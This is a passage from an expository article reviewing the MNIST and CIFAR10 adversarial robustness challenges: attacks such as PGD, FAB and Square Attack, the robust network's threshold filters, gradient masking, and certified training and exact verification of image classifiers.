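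How well the conjecture held up depends on which version of PGD it refers to. The best attack on the leaderboard fooled the network on only 21 more images than tuned PGD with 1,800 restarts, which fits the claim that nothing does *much* better. But it fooled the network on 162 more images than the lab's own version, which used 50 restarts and no tuning. The lab had trained the network on an even weaker version, a single run of forty steps.

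Defending a network by training it on a stronger attack can take much longer. When Wang and colleagues trained a small network on the Interval Attack, it took about 15.5 hours to reach 80% accuracy under attack, 47 times as long as training on PGD.

### The same contest on two other networks

The lab also ran a CIFAR10 version of the contest, with a limit of 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The contest page, *cifar10 challenge* (2017), lists 47.04% as the lab's own best white-box result, from a single run of 20-step PGD. Zheng added ten restarts in August 2018 and got 45.21%. Gowal and colleagues then lowered accuracy to 44.03% by mixing MultiTargeted with PGD. That drop of 1.18 points is not far from the 1.62 on MNIST.

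On CIFAR10, by contrast, plain PGD with 1,000 steps and 180 restarts lowered accuracy only to 44.51%, and extra restarts hardly helped. MultiTargeted with one run for each wrong class lowered accuracy further than PGD with hundreds of restarts. Gowal and colleagues found that the CIFAR10 network's scores are almost linear within the allowed range, which is the case their proof covers.

Varied starting points also helped far more on CIFAR10, where with 20 restarts they lowered accuracy by 1.61 points, compared with 0.10 on MNIST. Tashiro and colleagues suggest this is because the CIFAR10 network has more non-linear layers. The near-linearity that Gowal and colleagues measured suggests another possible explanation. If the slopes are nearly the same throughout the range, runs from random pixels all climb towards the same place unless they are deliberately pushed in another direction. On the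 MNIST network, random starting points already lead to different peaks.

The other comparison is with an MNIST network trained with TRADES, a method by Hongyang Zhang and colleagues. TRADES minimizes the ordinary loss on unaltered images plus a penalty for how much the network's output can change within the allowed range, again with a limit of 0.3. The developers' 1,000-step attack left this network 95.60% accurate. The open-source software index ecosyste.ms has a copy of the TRADES leaderboard in its entry *TRADES (TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization)*.

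In June 2019, the FAB attack lowered the model's accuracy to 93.33%. Croce and Hein (2019) introduced it in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. FAB looks for the smallest change that fools a network, whereas PGD looks for any such change within the limit. At each step, FAB treats the boundary between the true digit and each wrong digit as flat and moves to the nearest one, while also pulling back towards the original image. After crossing a boundary, it goes a tenth of the way back to the original and searches for a smaller change. The attack succeeds on an image if the smallest change it finds is within 0.3. FAB has no step size to tune, but it still benefits from random restarts.

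In March 2020, Square Attack lowered the model's accuracy to 92.58%, again without using gradients. The model classified 75 fewer images correctly than it had under FAB. Three more entries reduced the number of correct images by only another 12, bringing accuracy to 92.46% in August 2021. Andriushchenko and colleagues add that Croce and Hein later tested nine MNIST networks with a set of attacks that included Square Attack, and it beat the white-box attacks on all nine.

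## How the model resists, and what its score leaves out

After four years of attacks, the network still classified 88% of the test images correctly. Much of this resistance comes from a simple trick in its first layer, which Mądry and colleagues found when they compared the weights of the public and secret networks with those of an ordinarily trained one.

Both robust networks used only 3 of their 32 first-layer filters. A filter normally combines a patch of neighboring pixels, but each of these three had just one non-zero weight, so its output depended on a single pixel. For a pixel of brightness x, the output is

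ReLU(αx − β)

where α and β are constants learned in training and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. With a positive α, the output is zero until the brightness reaches the threshold β/α, and then it rises steadily.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5, which puts the threshold at 0.5. An attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, but the output stays at zero because the pixel is still below the threshold. If the attacker lowers a white pixel from 1 to 0.7, the output falls from 0.5 to 0.2. So a single filter of this kind blocks every change the attacker can make to a black pixel, but not changes to a white one.

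Two filters together could block changes to both black and white pixels. Subtracting the output of a filter with a threshold of 0.6 from that of one with a threshold of 0.4 gives 0 for any brightness up to 0.4 and 0.2 for any brightness above 0.6, so no allowed change to either kind of pixel affects the result. The three filters have different thresholds, and the second layer could do the subtraction, but Mądry and colleagues don't report whether it does.

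The trick works because MNIST images are nearly black and white. Tramèr and colleagues found that in an average image, over 80% of the pixels are pure black or pure white, and only 6% have a brightness between 0.2 and 0.8. A change of 0.3 can push only those 6%, about 47 pixels, across a threshold of 0.5.

The robust networks also had unusual biases in their last layer. A bias is a fixed amount added to a digit's score whatever the image shows. These biases differed widely between digits, and in much the same way in both networks. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are especially vulnerable to attack, and that the networks learned to predict them less readily.

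That three filters are enough is odd, because the lab also found that robust training needs a large network. Small networks trained on PGD examples could give the same answer for every image, although the same networks classified digits well after ordinary training. Perhaps the spare filters help training find good thresholds even though the finished network doesn't use them.

### Getting the same effect without adversarial training

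Mądry and colleagues tried building the features they had found, including thresholds, into networks by hand. If thresholds provide most of the robustness, this should make the computationally intensive training unnecessary, but PGD made the hand-built networks misclassify every test image.

Tramèr and colleagues succeeded with an even simpler method. They *binarized* the inputs to an ordinary network, rounding every pixel to black or white before the network processed it. An attack equivalent to PGD without a random start, with full access to the weights, caused an error rate of at most 11.4%, so accuracy was at least 88.6%, about the same as the challenge network's. The two attempts may have had such different results because rounding completely removes changes to white pixels, while a single threshold filter lets them through.

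However, Tramèr and colleagues report only one attack, and rounding hinders attacks that follow gradients because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. Schott, Rauber and colleagues tested their own binarized network against a much wider set of attacks in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (2018). Some used a stand-in gradient for the rounding step, and others needed no gradient. Together, the attacks lowered the binarized network's accuracy to 64% at the 0.3 limit, compared with 88% for the challenge network and 0% for an ordinary one.

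So binarization explains much but not all of the robustness. The gray pixels probably account for the images that the binarized network got wrong. In a separate test, changing 11 well-chosen pixels was enough to fool it on half of the images. An attacker under the 0.3 rule can flip only the gray pixels, about 47 in an average image.

The gap between 64% and 88% also depends on the limit chosen. Schott and colleagues measured the smallest change that fooled each network on each image, and the median was 0.34 for both. The challenge network's accuracy therefore falls from 88% at a limit of 0.3 to about 50% at 0.34. A third network, the team's own, classifies an image by finding which of ten learned digit generators can best reproduce it. Its binarized version was only 77% accurate at 0.3, but its median was 0.44. The team notes that at a limit of 0.35 it would have scored well above the challenge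 network.

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues argue generally against judging a network at one fixed limit. Two networks can have similar scores at that limit even if a slightly higher one would make only one of them fail on many images. They propose reporting, for every image, the largest change that provably leaves the answer correct.

### Attacks outside the 0.3 rule

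The thresholds protect black pixels because an attacker can't change any pixel by more than 0.3. An attacker allowed to change a few pixels by more than that could turn them white.

Schott and colleagues tested this by limiting the number of changed pixels (the *l0* measure) and letting each change by any amount. Their attack adds black and white specks until the network misreads the image, then restores as many pixels as it can while keeping the image misread. By this measure, PGD adversarial training had made the challenge network easier to fool. With up to 12 pixels changed, its accuracy was 0%, while an ordinary network kept 19%. The median number of changed pixels needed to fool it was 4, compared with 9 for the ordinary network.

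The *l2* measure is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An l2 limit of 2.5 lets an attacker turn six black pixels white, since √6 is about 2.45, or change all 784 pixels by about 0.09 each. The team that developed Square Attack, the gradient-free search with random squares, compared it with PGD on the lab's network under three l2 limits:

| l2 limit | PGD, 1 run | PGD, 10 runs | PGD, 100 runs | Square Attack, 1 run |
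|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 67.4% | 59.8% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 51.3% | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 29.8% | 12.7% | 0.6% |

At a perturbation limit of 2.5, increasing the number of PGD runs from 1 to 100 lowered accuracy by 33 points, but a single run of Square Attack still left accuracy far lower than 100 runs of PGD did. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, and it shouldn't lower accuracy so much more than PGD if the model's gradients are a good guide for attacks, so this is gradient masking.

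The threshold filters are a likely cause. Below the threshold, a filter's output is flat at zero, so the gradient PGD follows does not indicate that making a black pixel much brighter would change the model's prediction. Random starts hardly help because they spread the budget over the whole image, and a shift of about 0.09 leaves a black pixel far below any threshold that protects it against a change of 0.3.

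Gradient masking probably didn't inflate the contest score much, though. Under the 0.3 rule, a black pixel can't reach such a threshold, so a gradient of zero is correct. Square Attack also did slightly worse there than the best gradient attacks.

The masking did mislead the lab about l2 attacks. Mądry and colleagues had tested the network against them with PGD and reported "quite good accuracy" even at a limit of 4.5, where the changes are large enough to confuse people. Schott and colleagues read the lab's graph as showing that the median change needed to fool the network was more than 5. They got a median of 1.4 with the Boundary Attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original, using only the network's predicted labels. At an l2 limit of 1.5, the challenge network's accuracy was 88% under their version of PGD, 37% under the Boundary Attack, and 35% under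 all their l2 attacks combined.

They conclude that the network is as easy to fool under l2 as an undefended one. This slightly overstates the result, because their undefended network kept only 8% accuracy at the same limit, with a median of 1.1. PGD adversarial training helped against l2 attacks, but much less than the lab's test had suggested.

Sharma and Chen used the *l1* measure, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Their attack searches for an image that fools three undefended networks at once while keeping a mix of the l1 and l2 measures small. They then tested these images on the lab's network, without using its weights. A confidence setting controls how far the wrong digit must lead on the undefended networks. The attack fooled the lab's network on 99.6% of 1,000 images at a setting of 50, and on 39.9% at a setting of 10. The largest change to any pixel averaged about 1.0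 at 50 and 0.8 at 10, so the contest would have disqualified these images.

Sharma and Chen argue that the l-infinity bound is a poor measure of visible change because their altered digits still look clean. But the clean-looking examples in their main comparison come from the setting of 10, where most attacks failed. At 50, the total change in an average image was equivalent to turning about 58 black pixels white.

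A change can be large by all of these measures and still be harmless to a human reader. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated the digits by 20 degrees, both the lab's network and their own binarized one still classified more than 95% of them correctly. Adding an attack within the usual 0.3 limit lowered both networks' accuracy to 65%, and also flipping five random pixels lowered it below 50%. The similar results suggest that the two networks have much the same weakness.

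Schott and colleagues conclude more broadly that even MNIST remains unsolved. They would consider it solved if a network were at least 99% accurate and the images that fooled it also looked ambiguous to people. Most of the challenge network's adversarial examples do not look ambiguous to people. Starting from random noise, the team also produced unrecognizable images that the network labeled as a one with over 90% confidence.

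In the network's defense, Mądry and colleagues stressed when they published their l2 results that they had trained it only against l-infinity changes of up to 0.3. They left better measures of visual similarity to future research.

This is a fair defense of the contest, since the lab stated the rule openly. It doesn't apply to the l2 results, because the lab reported that the model resisted l2 attacks based only on PGD.

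### Proof instead of attacks

An attack can only lower the upper bound on robust accuracy. For each image, *exact verification* either finds an allowed change that fools the network or proves that none exists. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) does this by translating the network into linear inequalities, with some variables that can only be 0 or 1.

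Each ReLU unit needs at most one switch. Let the unit's input x lie between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, and let a be a switch that is either 0 or 1. The output y = ReLU(x) is then exactly what these inequalities allow:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u · a, y ≤ x − l · (1 − a)

If a is 0, the first and third force y to be 0. If a is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal x. A solver then searches for an allowed image and switch settings that give some wrong digit a higher score than the true one. With n switches there are up to 2^n combinations, so the method depends on removing switches. A unit needs no switch if the bounds show that it stays on or stays off for every allowed change.

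Tjeng and colleagues got exact answers for all 10,000 test images on several small networks. Four of them had the same design, and a method that minimizes a provable bound on the loss had trained each for a different limit:

| l-infinity limit | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 |
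| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 |

PGD missed more adversarial examples as the limit grew. At 0.3, it overstated robust accuracy by about three points. The gap for the challenge network could well be smaller, since researchers spent years attacking it with far more computing power.

Tjeng and colleagues did not verify the challenge network, and the leaderboard gives only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. Networks trained on PGD are hard to verify. One with the same design as the four above, trained on PGD for a limit of 0.1, took an average of 136 seconds per image, compared with 3.5 seconds for its provably trained counterpart. The PGD-trained network had more than four times as many units that might switch. With up to 20 minutes per image, the team could only place its robust accuracy between 92.79% and 95.79%.

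The challenge network is larger and its perturbation limit is three times as high, which should make verification harder still. The network's thresholds might help a little, because a filter with a threshold above 0.3 is provably off at every black pixel.

PGD adversarial training has been proven to work on a much smaller network. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports tests on a network with three layers of 24 units, in which a solver searched for the smallest l-infinity change that produces a chosen wrong answer. In the 35 cases that the solver finished for both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network, training raised the average smallest change from 0.039 to 0.165. Because these are exact minimums, no future attack can reduce that gain. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, training made the network slightly easier to fool.

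### Training a network to be provable

Certified training makes the proof part of the training. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, start with the range of values each pixel can take and compute a range for every unit, layer by layer. If a layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds b, and the input ranges have midpoints μ and half-widths r, the output ranges have

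midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r

If the true digit's lowest possible score ends up above every other digit's highest possible score, no allowed change can fool the network.

The ranges are often much too wide because the method doesn't track how units depend on each other. Suppose two pixels p and q can each be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. One unit computes p − q, which lies between −0.6 and 0.6, and another outputs q. Their sum is p, which lies between 0.2 and 0.8, but adding the two ranges gives −0.4 to 1.4.

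Training can make this matter less. Gowal and colleagues minimized a mix of the ordinary loss and the loss at the worst scores within the computed ranges, while slowly raising the limit from zero. At a limit of 0.3, their best MNIST network reached a certified accuracy of 91.95%, compared with 80.68% for the previous best. They could certify 91.79% with the simple ranges alone, and a slow exact solver added the remaining 0.16 points.

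Under the 0.3 rule, the certified network's accuracy is at least 91.95% and the challenge network's is at most 88.00%, so the certified network is more robust by at least 3.95 points. The networks differ in design as well as training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the training method. When Gowal and colleagues compared networks of similar size under PGD attacks, the ones trained on PGD usually did slightly better, except at the largest size.

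Newer methods combine the two approaches by adding the loss on PGD examples, which underestimates the worst case, to the loss from the computed ranges, which overestimates it. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replace the first loss with one that trains the network to give the same answers on altered images as a PGD-trained teacher network gives on the originals.

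The best certified accuracy today is probably above the 91.95% from 2018, but perhaps not by much. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned the leading methods under equal budgets and found that recent progress was much smaller than the original papers suggested, especially at larger limits. Earlier comparisons often used poorly tuned versions.
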